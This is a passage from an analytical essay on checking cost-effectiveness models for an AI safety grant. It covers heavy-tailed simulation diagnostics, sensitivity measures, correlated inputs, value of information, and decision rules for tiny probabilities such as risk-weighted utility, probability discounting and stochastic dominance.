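A σ of 4 corresponds to a 90% interval that spans a factor of about 500,000. With 10,000 draws, most runs would underestimate the mean and a few would greatly overestimate it, because 61% of the mean comes from values that occur less than once in 10,000 draws.

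Multiplying the means of the independent inputs gives the mean of the worked grant without a simulation. More complicated models do need simulation, and importance sampling can make it more efficient. The modeller draws high values more often than they occur in the model's distribution, then gives those draws less weight to compensate. For a pure log-normal, raising the mean of the logarithm by σ² removes the sampling error, because every weighted draw then equals the log-normal's mean.

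More draws reduce the error much less when the variance is infinite, as it is for a power law with α below 2. The largest of N draws is typically about N^(1/α) times the smallest possible value, so it adds about N^(1/α − 1) times that value to the average. When α is between 1 and 2, the error shrinks at that rate as N grows. Halving the error takes four times as many draws when the variance is finite, eight times as many when α is 1.5, and about 2,000 times as many when α is 1.1.

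The standard error that ordinary software prints doesn't reveal this problem, because any finite set of draws has a finite variance. Stan's *pareto diagnostics*, a guide to tools for checking simulations, includes draws from a Cauchy distribution, which has no mean. The usual convergence diagnostics for these draws looked good, and the software still reported a mean of 0.33 with a standard error of 1.5.

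The guide recommends a diagnostic called Pareto k, the estimated shape of the tail. It is the same as ξ in the generalised Pareto distribution, and for a power law it equals 1/α. If the true k is 0.5 or more, the variance is infinite, and if it is 1 or more, the mean is infinite too. In *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015) estimate k by fitting a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest draws, which under their rule are the top 300 in a run of 10,000. They also suggest replacing those draws with the values expected from the fitted tail, which makes the estimated mean more stable but adds a small bias. They found that when k was above about 0.7, even this smoothed mean converged too slowly to be useful.

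The grant in the worked example would probably fail this test with 10,000 draws. The k that matches its top 3% is about 0.8, even though a log-normal has finite variance. With a million draws, the rule uses only the top 0.3%, where k is about 0.6, and the sampling error falls to 1.5%. More generally, according to Stan, a distribution with finite variance can behave like one with infinite variance until the sample is very large.

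Pareto k describes only the values the simulation drew, so it can look excellent in a run that drew no rare successes. In models that simulate rare events, such as Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model, the modeller should also count how many draws contain the event.

### Dividing the spread among the inputs

Once the simulation is reliable, the modeller can calculate how much each input contributes to the uncertainty. When independent inputs are multiplied, the variances of their logarithms sum to the variance of the product's logarithm. In the worked grant, these variances are 1.07 for the probability of catastrophe and 4.41 for the share removed, so the share removed accounts for about 80% of the total.

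Many modellers change one input at a time and leave the rest at their central values. In *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019) reviewed 280 highly cited papers and found that 42% failed to explore the possible combinations of inputs properly. They argue geometrically that changing inputs one at a time never reaches the corners of the input space, where several inputs are extreme at once. With ten inputs, more than 99.75% of the space goes unexplored.

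Testing one input at a time misses the results that matter even for the worked grant, which has only two inputs. The highest figure that such a test of the two intervals would produce is 43,800 lives saved, with the probability at its median and the share removed at its 95th percentile. Half of the expected lives come from draws in which the grant saves more than 320,000. Moving the probability across its interval changes the result 30-fold, while moving the share removed across its interval changes it 1,000-fold. The test ranks the inputs correctly here because the model is a plain product, but in a model with more complicated interactions, even the ranking could be wrong.

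Statistical software often uses Sobol' indices to divide the variance of the result itself among the inputs. An input's first-order index is the fraction by which the variance would fall, on average, if the modeller learned that input's true value. Its total index also includes the variance it causes jointly with other inputs. For a heavy-tailed result, the two indices can be very different.

| Measure | Share of risk removed | Probability of catastrophe |
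|---|---|---|
| Share of the variance of the logarithm | 80% | 20% |
| First-order index for lives saved | 34% | 0.8% |
| Total index for lives saved | 99% | 66% |

The probability of catastrophe looks irrelevant by its first-order index but important by its total index, because only the total index includes interactions between inputs. About 65% of the variance comes from the two inputs acting together, mainly in draws where both are high.

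These indices are also hard to estimate. Plischke (2013), in *Transformations and Invariance in Global Sensitivity Analysis*, tested a product of two log-normals that contribute 20% and 80% of the variance of its logarithm, almost exactly the split in the worked grant. The estimates did not converge when he used the raw results. They converged when he took logarithms first, but they then described a different quantity and he could not convert them back. Borgonovo, Tarantola and colleagues (2014), in *Transformations and invariance in the sensitivity analysis of computer experiments*, warn that such conversions can mislead. If the result has a power-law tail with α below 2, its variance is infinite and the indices are meaningless, but software will still report values for them.

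Learning more can even increase variance, as *Moment Independent Importance Measures* (Borgonovo, Castaings and Tarantola, 2012) illustrates. In the worked grant, the number of lives saved has a standard deviation of about 331,000. If the funder learned that the probability of catastrophe was exactly 30%, the standard deviation would rise to about 620,000.

An alternative, the delta measure, compares whole distributions. For each possible value of an input, the modeller draws the result's density curve before and after learning that value, and takes half the area between the two curves. Delta is the average of these half-areas over all possible values. It is 0 if learning the input never changes the distribution, and it can't exceed 1. Numerical integration gives about 0.51 for the share removed and 0.16 for the probability. Delta is the same for lives and for the logarithm of lives, so a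 modeller can estimate it on the logarithmic scale, where the calculation is more stable.

That stability is a drawback for anyone who cares about the mean. If every result in the worked grant's top 1% became ten times as large, the order of the results and delta would stay the same, but the expected number of lives would rise more than fivefold. *Comparison of global sensitivity analysis methods for a fire spread model* (2024) describes a heavy-tailed model in which the variance-based index puts one input far ahead of another, while two of three whole-distribution measures reverse that ranking. The paper favors the whole-distribution measures. But fixing the input that the variance-based index ranked first removed the heavy tail, so a funder who relies on a mean would want to investigate that input.

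Measures based on optimal transport are a compromise. They compare the same two distributions but count how far probability has to move to turn one into the other, so the size of extreme results matters again. In the version that *gsaot* (2025) implements, one component is half the variance-based index, so infinite variance would still be a problem. Estimates of these indices come out above zero even for irrelevant inputs, so *Which modelling choices shape your interpolation map?* (2026) includes a random dummy input and treats its score as the noise level. A modeller can do the same with most other measures.

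Splitting the variance of the logarithm among the inputs is simple and stable, but it reveals little about the tail. If the share removed follows the power law with the same interval, its part of the variance rises only from 80% to 84%, even though its uncapped mean becomes infinite. The method also fails if a grant might backfire, because negative results have no logarithm. Hart and Gremaud (2018) point out in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* that the ranking of inputs by Sobol' indices can also change with the inputs' distributions. The modeller should therefore repeat this check for each distribution shape that seems plausible.

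### Correlating the inputs

Most models include an unstated assumption that their inputs are independent. If the logarithms of two log-normal inputs have a correlation of ρ, the mean of their product is e^(ρσ₁σ₂) times what it would be under independence. For the worked grant, σ₁σ₂ is 1.03 × 2.10, or 2.17.

| Correlation | Effect on expected lives | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | divided by 8.8 | $4,090 |
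| −0.5 | divided by 3.0 | $1,380 |
| 0 | none | $466 |
| 0.5 | multiplied by 3.0 | $157 |

To simulate correlation between two inputs, the modeller draws two independent values, z₁ and w, from a standard normal distribution and sets z₂ = ρz₁ + √(1 − ρ²) × w. Then z₁ determines one input and z₂ the other. Each input's interval stays the same whatever the value of ρ, so the expert's separate estimates of the inputs can't determine ρ.

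A negative correlation between the level of risk and the share of it a grant removes seems at least as plausible as a positive one. If AI is dangerous because the safety problem is very hard, a grant removes the smallest share of the risk in the worlds where the risk is highest. Even a correlation of −1 would leave the grant in the worked example just ahead of a $5,000 benchmark, so the funder doesn't need to settle the question.

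Correlation between inputs also interferes with the checks above. At ρ = 0.5, the sampling error with 10,000 draws triples to about 46%. About 28% of the logarithm's variance then can't be attributed to either input alone, so there is no unique way to divide it. Borgonovo and colleagues cite an example in which an input that doesn't appear in the model's formula gets a share of the variance purely because of a correlation. According to *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), the most widely used estimators of Sobol' indices can't handle dependent inputs, though several authors have devised ways around this.

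A single correlation coefficient can't describe every kind of dependence. Two inputs might be unrelated over most of their range and move together only at the extremes, which would change the mean more than you would expect from the coefficient. The dependence can also involve something the modeller left out, such as a higher chance of backfiring in the worlds that contain most of the value. It is often easier to describe two or three worlds and estimate the inputs in each than to choose a correlation coefficient.

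### Finding the break-even values

A funder ultimately wants to know whether to make the grant, so the modeller should find out how far each assumption has to move before the answer changes. The worked grant beats its benchmark by a factor of 10.7. With all other assumptions unchanged, it falls below the benchmark if:

- the mean probability of catastrophe is below 0.87%, instead of 9.3%
- the mean share removed is below one in 374,000, instead of one in 35,000
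- the top of the interval for the share removed is one in 100,000, instead of one in 10,000
- the chance of backfiring is above 45%, if harms would be as large as benefits
- the benchmark saves a life for less than $466

The expert is 95% confident that the probability of catastrophe is above 1%, so a funder who accepts that interval doesn't need to debate this input further. The upper bound on the share of the risk removed is much less certain, because two careful experts could easily differ by a factor of ten about the largest effect such a grant might have.

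Break-even values can make a grant look safer than it is, because each one changes only one assumption. If the mean probability and the mean share removed were both 3.3 times too high, the grant would no longer break even, and neither error would be unusual. A break-even value also doesn't show how likely the input is to lie beyond it. The last check includes that likelihood.

### Calculating the value of information

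The value of information is how much someone could expect a decision to improve, on average, if they learned more before making it. The concept is now well established in health economics. *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity* (2021) traces its use as a sensitivity measure to Felli and Hazen, who proposed it for medical decisions in the 1990s. *Report of the WHO technical consultation*, on vaccines and antibodies against a respiratory virus, describes the value of learning one input as what decision-makers would pay for an exact estimate of it.

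In the worked example, the funder initially chooses the grant because it saves 21,400 lives in expectation, compared with 2,000 for the benchmark. But in about 56% of draws of the two inputs, the grant saves fewer than 2,000 lives, so a funder who knew both inputs beforehand would choose the benchmark instead. The gain from switching is 2,000 minus the number of lives the grant would have saved. In the other draws the funder keeps the grant and gains nothing. The average gain across all draws is about 810 lives.

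If the funder can learn only the share removed, the probability of catastrophe stays at its mean of 9.3%. The funder then switches to the benchmark if the share is below one in 374,000, which has a 47% chance of being true. This information is worth about 620 lives. Learning only the probability of catastrophe is worth about 23 lives, because the funder would switch only if it were below 0.87%, which has about a 4% chance of being true.

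For log-normal inputs and a grant that currently beats its benchmark, the formula is

value of learning an input = B × Φ(d) − M × Φ(d − σ), where d = ln(B/M)/σ + σ/2

Here B is the number of lives the benchmark saves, M is the number the grant is expected to save, σ is the value for the input the funder learns, and Φ(d) is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution is below d. If the funder learns both inputs, σ is 2.34.

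Modellers can also estimate these values from the draws they already have. Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, plot each option's net benefit against the input and fit a smooth curve to estimate the option's average net benefit at each input value. They use the curves only to choose an option for each draw, then average the actual net benefits of those choices. With a heavy-tailed result, a few huge draws can distort the curves, so an exact formula for the average is better if the modeller has one.

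### Why the value of information is the better guide

Unlike variance shares, which depend only on the model, the value of information also depends on the choice the funder faces. The table shows how much the worked grant's figures change with the benchmark. The dollar figures value each life at the benchmark's price.

| Benchmark | Learn both inputs | Learn the share removed | Learn the probability |
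|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 per life | 810 lives ($4.1 million) | 620 lives ($3.1 million) | 23 lives ($0.1 million) |
| $466 per life | 16,300 lives ($7.6 million) | 15,100 lives ($7.1 million) | 8,500 lives ($3.9 million) |
| $300 per life | 15,000 lives ($4.5 million) | 13,700 lives ($4.1 million) | 5,700 lives ($1.7 million) |

The probability of catastrophe accounts for 20% of the logarithm's variance in every row, but the value of studying it depends on the benchmark. For this one decision, a study would be worth at most about $113,000 with a $5,000 benchmark, but could be worth $3.9 million with a $466 benchmark, at which the grant and the alternative are equally good.

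Real projects show the same pattern. Straub and colleagues examined a plan for a flood basin on the Danube with an expected net benefit of about €6.8 million. Learning the true size of the indirect flood damage was worth up to €215,000. When they lowered the discount rate from 2% to 1%, the plan became so clearly worthwhile that the value of learning any input fell to practically zero, while the Sobol' indices stayed the same. They also studied three possible sites for storing Swiss nuclear waste. The rate at which the rock is rising had a large Sobol' index at every site, but learning it was worth nothing for choosing between them because the same site was always the least likely to be exposed by erosion.

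Learning an input's true value can be worth little even when nobody knows whether it is positive or negative. In *Cost-Effectiveness of App-Guided Self-Management for Posttraumatic Stress*, a Swedish trial could not establish whether an app improved or worsened its users' health. Knowing the health effect for certain was worth SEK 12 (about one dollar), compared with SEK 4.9 million for knowing the app's effect on health care use. The app saved an estimated SEK 46,000 or so per person, and even a health effect at the bottom of its 95% interval would cancel less than a quarter of that.

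Straub and colleagues also show that a Sobol' index equals the relative value of information, and so suits a decision, when the loss from a wrong choice grows with the square of the error, as it might for an engineer choosing the size of a structure. This condition doesn't hold for a funder choosing between a grant and its benchmark, who loses nothing from an error that doesn't change which option looks better.

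The value of information can also be less sensitive to the tail than the mean is. If the share removed follows the power law with a cap of 100%, the expected number of lives rises 26-fold, but the value of learning the share only doubles, to about 1,230 lives. The funder already prefers the grant, so learning the share helps only by revealing cases in which the grant does little, and it can never be worth more than the benchmark's 2,000 lives.

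This protection disappears if the funder currently prefers the benchmark, because information is then valuable for revealing rare, enormous successes. Uncertainty about the distribution's shape can also matter a great deal. Take the earlier funder who gives the log-normal 90% and the capped power law 10%, and suppose the benchmark costs $300 per life. The grant beats the benchmark under this mixture but would not under the log-normal alone, so learning the correct shape would be worth about 10,700 lives. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) addresses this kind of problem by calculating values over a set of possible distributions instead of a single one.

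All these figures are upper limits, because real studies don't give perfect answers. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* uses the term *value of sample information* for what an imperfect study is worth. Suppose a study produces an independent estimate of the share removed that is as uncertain as the expert's. With the $5,000 benchmark, the study is worth about 190 lives, or $930,000, less than a third of the value of knowing the share exactly. If no study could produce an estimate even that good, the money is better spent on the grant or the alternative.

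The modeller also has to separate facts someone could learn from outcomes nobody can know in advance. If a simulation draws whether the grant prevents a catastrophe, a careless calculation of the value of perfect information will include the value of foreseeing that event. For the worked grant, this would raise the result from 810 lives to almost 2,000. Straub and colleagues recommend averaging over such events first, which avoids the problem.

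Because all AI safety grants share the same probability of catastrophe, learning it could improve many decisions. For a funder with 100 grants like this one, learning the probability would be worth about 2,300 lives, or $11 million, compared with 23 lives for a single grant.

### What a model report should disclose

Readers can repeat most of these checks if the modeller gives them the right information. A report on a cost-effectiveness model should include:

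- the formula, the units of every quantity and the code
- the interval for each input, its confidence level and where it came from
- the shape of each distribution, and whether the modeller or the software's default chose it
- whether each single number is a mean, a median or a best guess
- every cap, the reason for it, and whether draws above it are discarded or set equal to it
- any correlations between inputs, and the chance and size of possible harm
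- the mean, the median and the share of the mean from the top 1% of draws
- the number of draws, the sampling error and Pareto k, if the result comes from a simulation
- the benchmark, the break-even values and the value of learning each important input

Checking the formula and units comes before the eight sensitivity checks because none of the eight is designed to find a mistake in them. Saltelli and colleagues point out that a sensitivity analysis explores only the assumptions the modeller chooses to vary. Jones varied five inputs ten million times, but the problem in his cost calculation affected every draw.

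## Does the verdict change if a funder gives less weight to unlikely outcomes?

The verdict on the worked grant depends on which unlikely outcomes the funder discounts. If a funder ignores the most optimistic values of the inputs, the grant falls behind a $5,000 benchmark only after they drop the best 15% of draws. But the chance that the grant itself prevents a catastrophe is about three in a million, and a funder who ignores that chance has no reason to make the grant.

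### Extreme inputs and decisive grants

In a draw from the top 1%, the probability of catastrophe might be 18%, and the grant might remove one part in 2,000 of that risk. The grant then has a 9 in 100,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe, which the model records as 720,000 lives saved. That figure is itself an average, because in the model the grant saves either eight billion people or nobody.

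A funder who ignores extreme inputs disregards draws like this one. The table shows the results if the funder assumes that the grant achieves nothing in the best draws.

| Best draws ignored | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21,400 | $466 |
| 1% | 10,600 | $944 |
| 5% | 5,200 | $1,920 |
| 10% | 3,100 | $3,220 |
| 15% | 2,060 | $4,850 |
| 20% | 1,440 | $6,970 |

The grant can still pass after this much discounting of unlikely outcomes only because its estimated cost-effectiveness is so far above the benchmark. If the benchmark were $1,000 per life, ignoring the best 1.2% of draws would be enough to reject the grant.

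Ignoring unlikely events is much harsher on the grant. Averaged over all draws, the grant has a 1 in 373,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring chances below 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old dies on a given day. Condorcet, a mathematician of the same period, suggested 1 in 144,768. The grant's chance is below both thresholds. Learning the true inputs would seldom change this, since the chance exceeds even Condorcet's lower threshold in only about 6% of draws.

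### Rules that replace the mean

The simplest rule is to set every probability below a threshold to zero and average what remains. *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (Kosonen, 2023) examines whether this kind of discounting undermines the case for work that affects the distant future. One of Kosonen's objections, according to a *Summary* of the paper, is that the answer depends on how finely someone describes the outcomes. Extinction by an asteroid on one particular day falls below any threshold, while extinction from a pandemic this century may not. Malaria nets have the same problem. If a net has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving a life and lasts 1,000 nights, its chance on any one night is about one in a million.

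Risk-weighted expected utility, developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, has no threshold. The funder ranks the possible results from worst (x₁) to best and calculates

value = x₁ + r(P₂) × (x₂ − x₁) + r(P₃) × (x₃ − x₂) + …

where P₂ is the chance of getting at least x₂, and so on. If r(P) = P, the value is the ordinary mean. A cautious funder uses an r that is smaller than P, so that improvements with a low chance of happening count for less.

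Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* illustrates degrees of caution with a choice between saving 10 people for certain and having some chance of saving 1,000. A risk-neutral person, who goes by the mean, takes the gamble if the chance is above 1%. A more cautious person might require a chance of at least 3% or 5%. If r has the form P^a, a is about 1.31 for the 3% threshold and 1.54 for the 5% threshold.

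A funder can also use a bounded utility function, in which each extra life saved adds less utility than the last and the total never exceeds a ceiling, B. One example is B × (1 − e^(−x/B)), where x is the number of lives saved. The ceiling keeps expected utility finite even if x follows a power law with an infinite mean.

The table applies these rules to the difference the grant makes. The benchmark almost certainly saves 2,000 lives, so its value is about 2,000 under every rule.

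| Rule | Value of the grant, in lives |
|---|---|
| Mean | 21,400 |
| Ignore chances below 1 in 144,768 | 0 |
| Risk-weighted, demanding 3% | 385 |
| Risk-weighted, demanding 5% | 22 |
| Bounded, ceiling of 100 million lives | 268 |
| Bounded, ceiling of 1 billion lives | 2,680 |

A funder would make the grant only if they were no more than mildly cautious. They would prefer the benchmark if they demanded a chance of just over 2% in the 10-or-1,000 choice, or if their ceiling was below about 750 million lives.

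These results come from applying the rules to the difference the funder makes. Buchak's theory concerns how the whole world turns out. Applied that way, the same caution favours the grant, because extinction is among the worst outcomes and a cautious funder gives extra weight to avoiding it. With a 9.3% risk of catastrophe and the 5% setting, the grant's value rises from 21,400 lives to about 31,300.

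Kosonen reaches a similar conclusion about a rule that ignores the very best and very worst states of the world. Worlds worse than extinction, such as those full of suffering, are likely enough that extinction isn't among the ignored states. A grant's small effect on the probability of extinction therefore still counts.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves drew the same distinction in an interview with 80,000 Hours. She said that someone who wants to be confident of making a difference should avoid work on extinction risk, but that wanting this confidence isn't what people normally mean by risk aversion.

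### Rethink Priorities' comparison of causes

In a 2023 analysis for Rethink Priorities, Laura Duffy applied several decision rules to existential risk work, animal welfare and global health. She modelled a risky existential risk project, with a large expected effect but a substantial chance of backfiring, and a conservative one that was more likely to help and less likely to do harm. Because nobody knows how long the benefits would last, she ran each project with two 90% intervals for their duration, 100 to 1,000 years and 10,000 to 100,000 years.

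The scores in the table are orders of magnitude per $1,000. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of benefit, 0 means between −10 and 10, and −3 means a loss of more than 1,000 units. The units can differ between columns, so the scores are best compared within a column.

| Project | Mean | Risk-weighted difference | Weighted linear utility | Cautious about inputs | Avoiding the worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
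| Risky, 10,000–100,000 years | 5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | 4 |
| Conservative, 10,000–100,000 years | 4 | −3 | −2 | 4 | 3 |
| Risky, 100–1,000 years | 3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | 2 |
| Conservative, 100–1,000 years | 2 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Cleaner water for farmed shrimp (hypothetical) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Malaria nets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second and third columns of scores concern whether the project is decisive. Weighted linear utility gives worse results more weight, regardless of their rank. At these moderate levels of caution, no existential risk project scores above zero under either rule. Duffy found that a donor who demands a 3% chance in the 10-or-1,000 choice would not want to fund any of them.

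The scores in the "Cautious about inputs" column count a reduction in risk even if it never proves decisive. They give extra weight to the simulations in which the expected reduction is smallest or negative. The conservative projects keep their scores under this method, and only the risky ones lose their positive scores. With less caution, the risky projects still score 3 and 1.

The last column applies Buchak's rule to the state of the world. The long-lasting risky project has the highest score, as it does under the mean. When Duffy also added strong caution about the inputs, that project's score fell to −4, while the long-lasting conservative project's score stayed at 3.

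The negative scores reflect possible harm as well as small chances of success. The grant in the worked example has no possible harm, so giving less weight to unlikely outcomes can reduce its value almost to zero but never below.

Caution also changes choices within a cause. Duffy compared malaria nets with a campaign for road safety laws that had about a 24% chance of success and nearly the same expected benefit. For a funder with low to moderate aversion to having no effect, the campaign's value relative to nets fell by at least half. The 5% setting above gives a similar result because it weights a 24% chance as 0.24^1.54, or about 0.11, which is less than half of 0.24.

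Duffy describes the models as works in progress. Many inputs are guesses, and the model of existential risk is deliberately simple. It covers a single small donation, so it leaves out diminishing returns, repeated giving and the benefits of spreading money across projects. It also counts only direct effects. The table is better evidence of how the rules work than of how good any project is.

One forum commenter applied Rethink Priorities' cross-cause tool to a large AI safety project, using the tool's placeholder settings. Under those settings, the project had a 97.3% chance of no effect. If it did have an effect, there was a 30% chance of harm, which would be 30% as large as the potential benefit. The project's value was negative under nearly all the risk-averse weightings.

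One commenter's rough calculation, using default numbers, shows how this can happen. The chance of a benefit is 1.89% and the chance of harm is 0.81%, and on an ordinary average the harm cancels only 13% of the benefit. If a funder applies the risk-weighted rule to these changes in risk, the value turns negative once they demand about a 4% chance in the 10-or-1,000 choice. The commenter put little weight on the exact figures, but concluded that funders should try to reduce uncertainty about whether a project helps or harms.

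### The case for keeping the mean

The most familiar argument for maximizing the mean is that doing so gives better results in the long run. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, gives the example of a disease that has infected 1,000 people. One response has a 50% chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody, while another saves 400 for certain. Many people would choose the safe response for a single outbreak. But over 100 independent outbreaks, the risky response has only a 2.8% chance of failing to save more people in total. Zhao argues that all but extremely risk-averse people would prefer a policy of always choosing the higher mean, and that they should follow the best policy in each decision.

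The argument requires that the risks be independent and that no single decision have far larger stakes than the rest. Both conditions are hard for AI safety grants to meet. Grants to prevent AI catastrophe all bear on the same event, so their outcomes aren't independent. Even if each grant addressed a separate catastrophe, a funder would need about 1.1 million grants like the one in the worked example, costing $11 trillion in total, for a 95% chance that at least one was decisive.

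Decision theorists more often defend expected utility by starting from rules of consistent choice. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, points out that these rules don't settle the question here, because they require a person to maximise the mean of some increasing function of lives saved, and that function can be bounded or sharply curved.

Rules that reject small chances also have problems. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* describes a series of trades, each of which makes success very slightly less likely and the reward vastly greater. Suppose that each trade lowers the chance by 1% of its current value and multiplies the lives saved by ten. Every trade looks attractive, but after about 1,280 of them the chance is down to three in a million. The post defends discounting by treating each small drop in probability as no drop at all. But to stop the series, the person has to add up the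 drops at some point, and then whether a trade is worth taking depends on the trades that came before it.

Donors who are cautious about the difference they make can also make the world worse. Suppose 10 people survive if a coin lands heads and none survive if it lands tails. A donor can change this so that nobody survives on heads and 11 people survive on tails. The chance that anyone survives is still 50%, and one more person survives in that case. But compared with doing nothing, the donor's action either loses 10 lives or saves 11, so a cautious donor may refuse.

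*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) argues that such preferences conflict with benevolence, defined as wanting the world to be better. It leaves open whether something else could justify the preferences. *Better difference-making views* proposes revised versions that avoid some of the problems, and notes that most of these could support risky bets even more strongly than the mean does.

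### How background uncertainty can favour the grant

The donor's option in the coin example stochastically dominates doing nothing: it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach at least one. Under almost every decision theory, people should choose a dominant option over the one it dominates. Tarsney shows that uncertainty about the rest of the universe can make the option with the higher mean dominant when it otherwise would not be.

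He starts with a gamble that is equally likely to save two lives or cause one death. It doesn't dominate doing nothing, because it might do harm. But someone who cares about the total value in the universe doesn't know how much there is already. For any total x, a win lifts the total to at least x if the existing value is up to two units short of it. A loss pulls the total below x if the existing value is at least x but less than one unit above it. The range where a win helps is twice as wide as the range where a loss hurts, so the gamble raises the chance of reaching x, whatever x is, if the probability density of the existing value never changes by more than a factor of two within three units.

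A bell curve always breaks this condition far enough into its tails, because its density falls by a larger factor with each equal step outward. Distributions with exponential or heavier tails meet it if they are wide enough. Tarsney argues that heavy tails are reasonable here because nobody knows how large the universe is. One prior that cosmologists have used gives the universe's volume a power-law tail with α = 2/3, which has an infinite mean.

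Using even heavier tails doesn't strengthen the result. Tarsney tried an exponential-tailed distribution for the background uncertainty, with a 95% interval of 1,000 lives. If a gamble has a 50% chance of causing one death, its chance of saving two lives must exceed 25% for its expected value to be positive, and 25.2% for it to dominate. A Cauchy distribution with the same interval but much heavier tails raises the dominance threshold to 26.0%. If success saves 2,000 lives, the expected value is positive above 0.025%, but dominance requires about 0.30% with exponential tails and 0.95% with the Cauchy. Long shots therefore need much wider background uncertainty for the two thresholds to be close.

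Tarsney estimates that the middle half of a reasonable distribution spans the value of at least a billion lives, and probably far more. Under his condition, with exponential tails, the worked grant dominates saving 2,000 people for certain if the middle half spans more than about 1.03 billion lives, just above his minimum. If it spans ten billion, a 1 in 2.4 million chance of being decisive would be enough, and the grant's chance is 1 in 373,000. Adding the 20% chance of backfiring from the earlier example removes nearly all of that margin.

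The background value has to be independent of the grant's result. Value in distant galaxies may qualify, but humanity's own future doesn't, because it depends on whether the catastrophe happens.

Tarsney goes further and proposes that people may choose any option that nothing else dominates. *Infinite Ethics 101* (2022) calls it absurd to leave two options unranked whenever neither dominates the other, and treats dominance as a backup for cases where expected values fail. Heavy-tailed models produce such cases. If two grants have uncapped power-law benefits with infinite means, expected value can't rank them, but a grant that is twice as effective as the other in every draw dominates it.

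Wilkinson's *The Unexpected Value of the Future* argues that the evidence supports a distribution for the value of humanity's future that has no defined mean, like a Cauchy distribution. Someone who relied on expected value alone could then not rank any real option above another. Wilkinson proposes extending expected value theory to solve this, but a funder who defends the ordinary mean against cautious rules first has to show that the mean exists.

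### Many funders' small chances together

Whether work passes a threshold depends on how funders divide it into grants. If their effects add up, three grants like the one in the worked example have a combined chance of being decisive above Condorcet's threshold, and the combined chance for 38 exceeds Buffon's. Under Condorcet's threshold, a funder could therefore approve the work as one $30 million grant but would reject it as three $10 million grants considered separately.

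Kosonen describes an asteroid heading for Earth. People have many cheap defences, each very unlikely to work, but launching them all would almost certainly stop it. If everyone ignores small chances, nobody launches any of them. She conservatively estimates that spending $10,000 on AI safety lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 10 billion, while spending $1 billion lowers it by at least 1 in 100,000. The second figure assumes only a 0.1% risk of extinction from AI this century and a 1% relative reduction in that risk.

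Pooling grants also helps under risk-weighted rules. Suppose a funder would give up saving 10 lives for certain only for at least a 3% chance of saving 1,000. For this funder, the grant in the worked example is worth 385 lives on its own, compared with 2,000 for the benchmark. A thousand such grants have a 0.27% chance of preventing the catastrophe, which is worth about 3.3 million lives under the same rule. The benchmark is worth two million if it can absorb $10 billion at the same cost per life. Pooling about 190 grants is enough to match the benchmark.

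A reader of the *Summary* objects that a funder who cares only about consequences has no reason to use the collective chance, because they can't choose other people's grants. The reader considers two justifications and doubts both. One is rule utilitarianism, which tells people to follow the rule that would have the best results if everyone followed it, and which is close to Zhao's view. The other is evidential decision theory, which treats a funder's choice as evidence of what similar funders will choose. The reader thinks the correlations between these choices may be too weak unless they extend across a very large multiverse.

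A foundation that makes hundreds of grants can consider them together without relying on either theory. Pooling makes it more likely that some grant is decisive, but it doesn't reduce errors in the inputs that all the grants share. If both inputs are at their medians, the thousand grants have a 0.017% chance of preventing the catastrophe instead of 0.27%, and even a risk-neutral foundation should prefer the benchmark.
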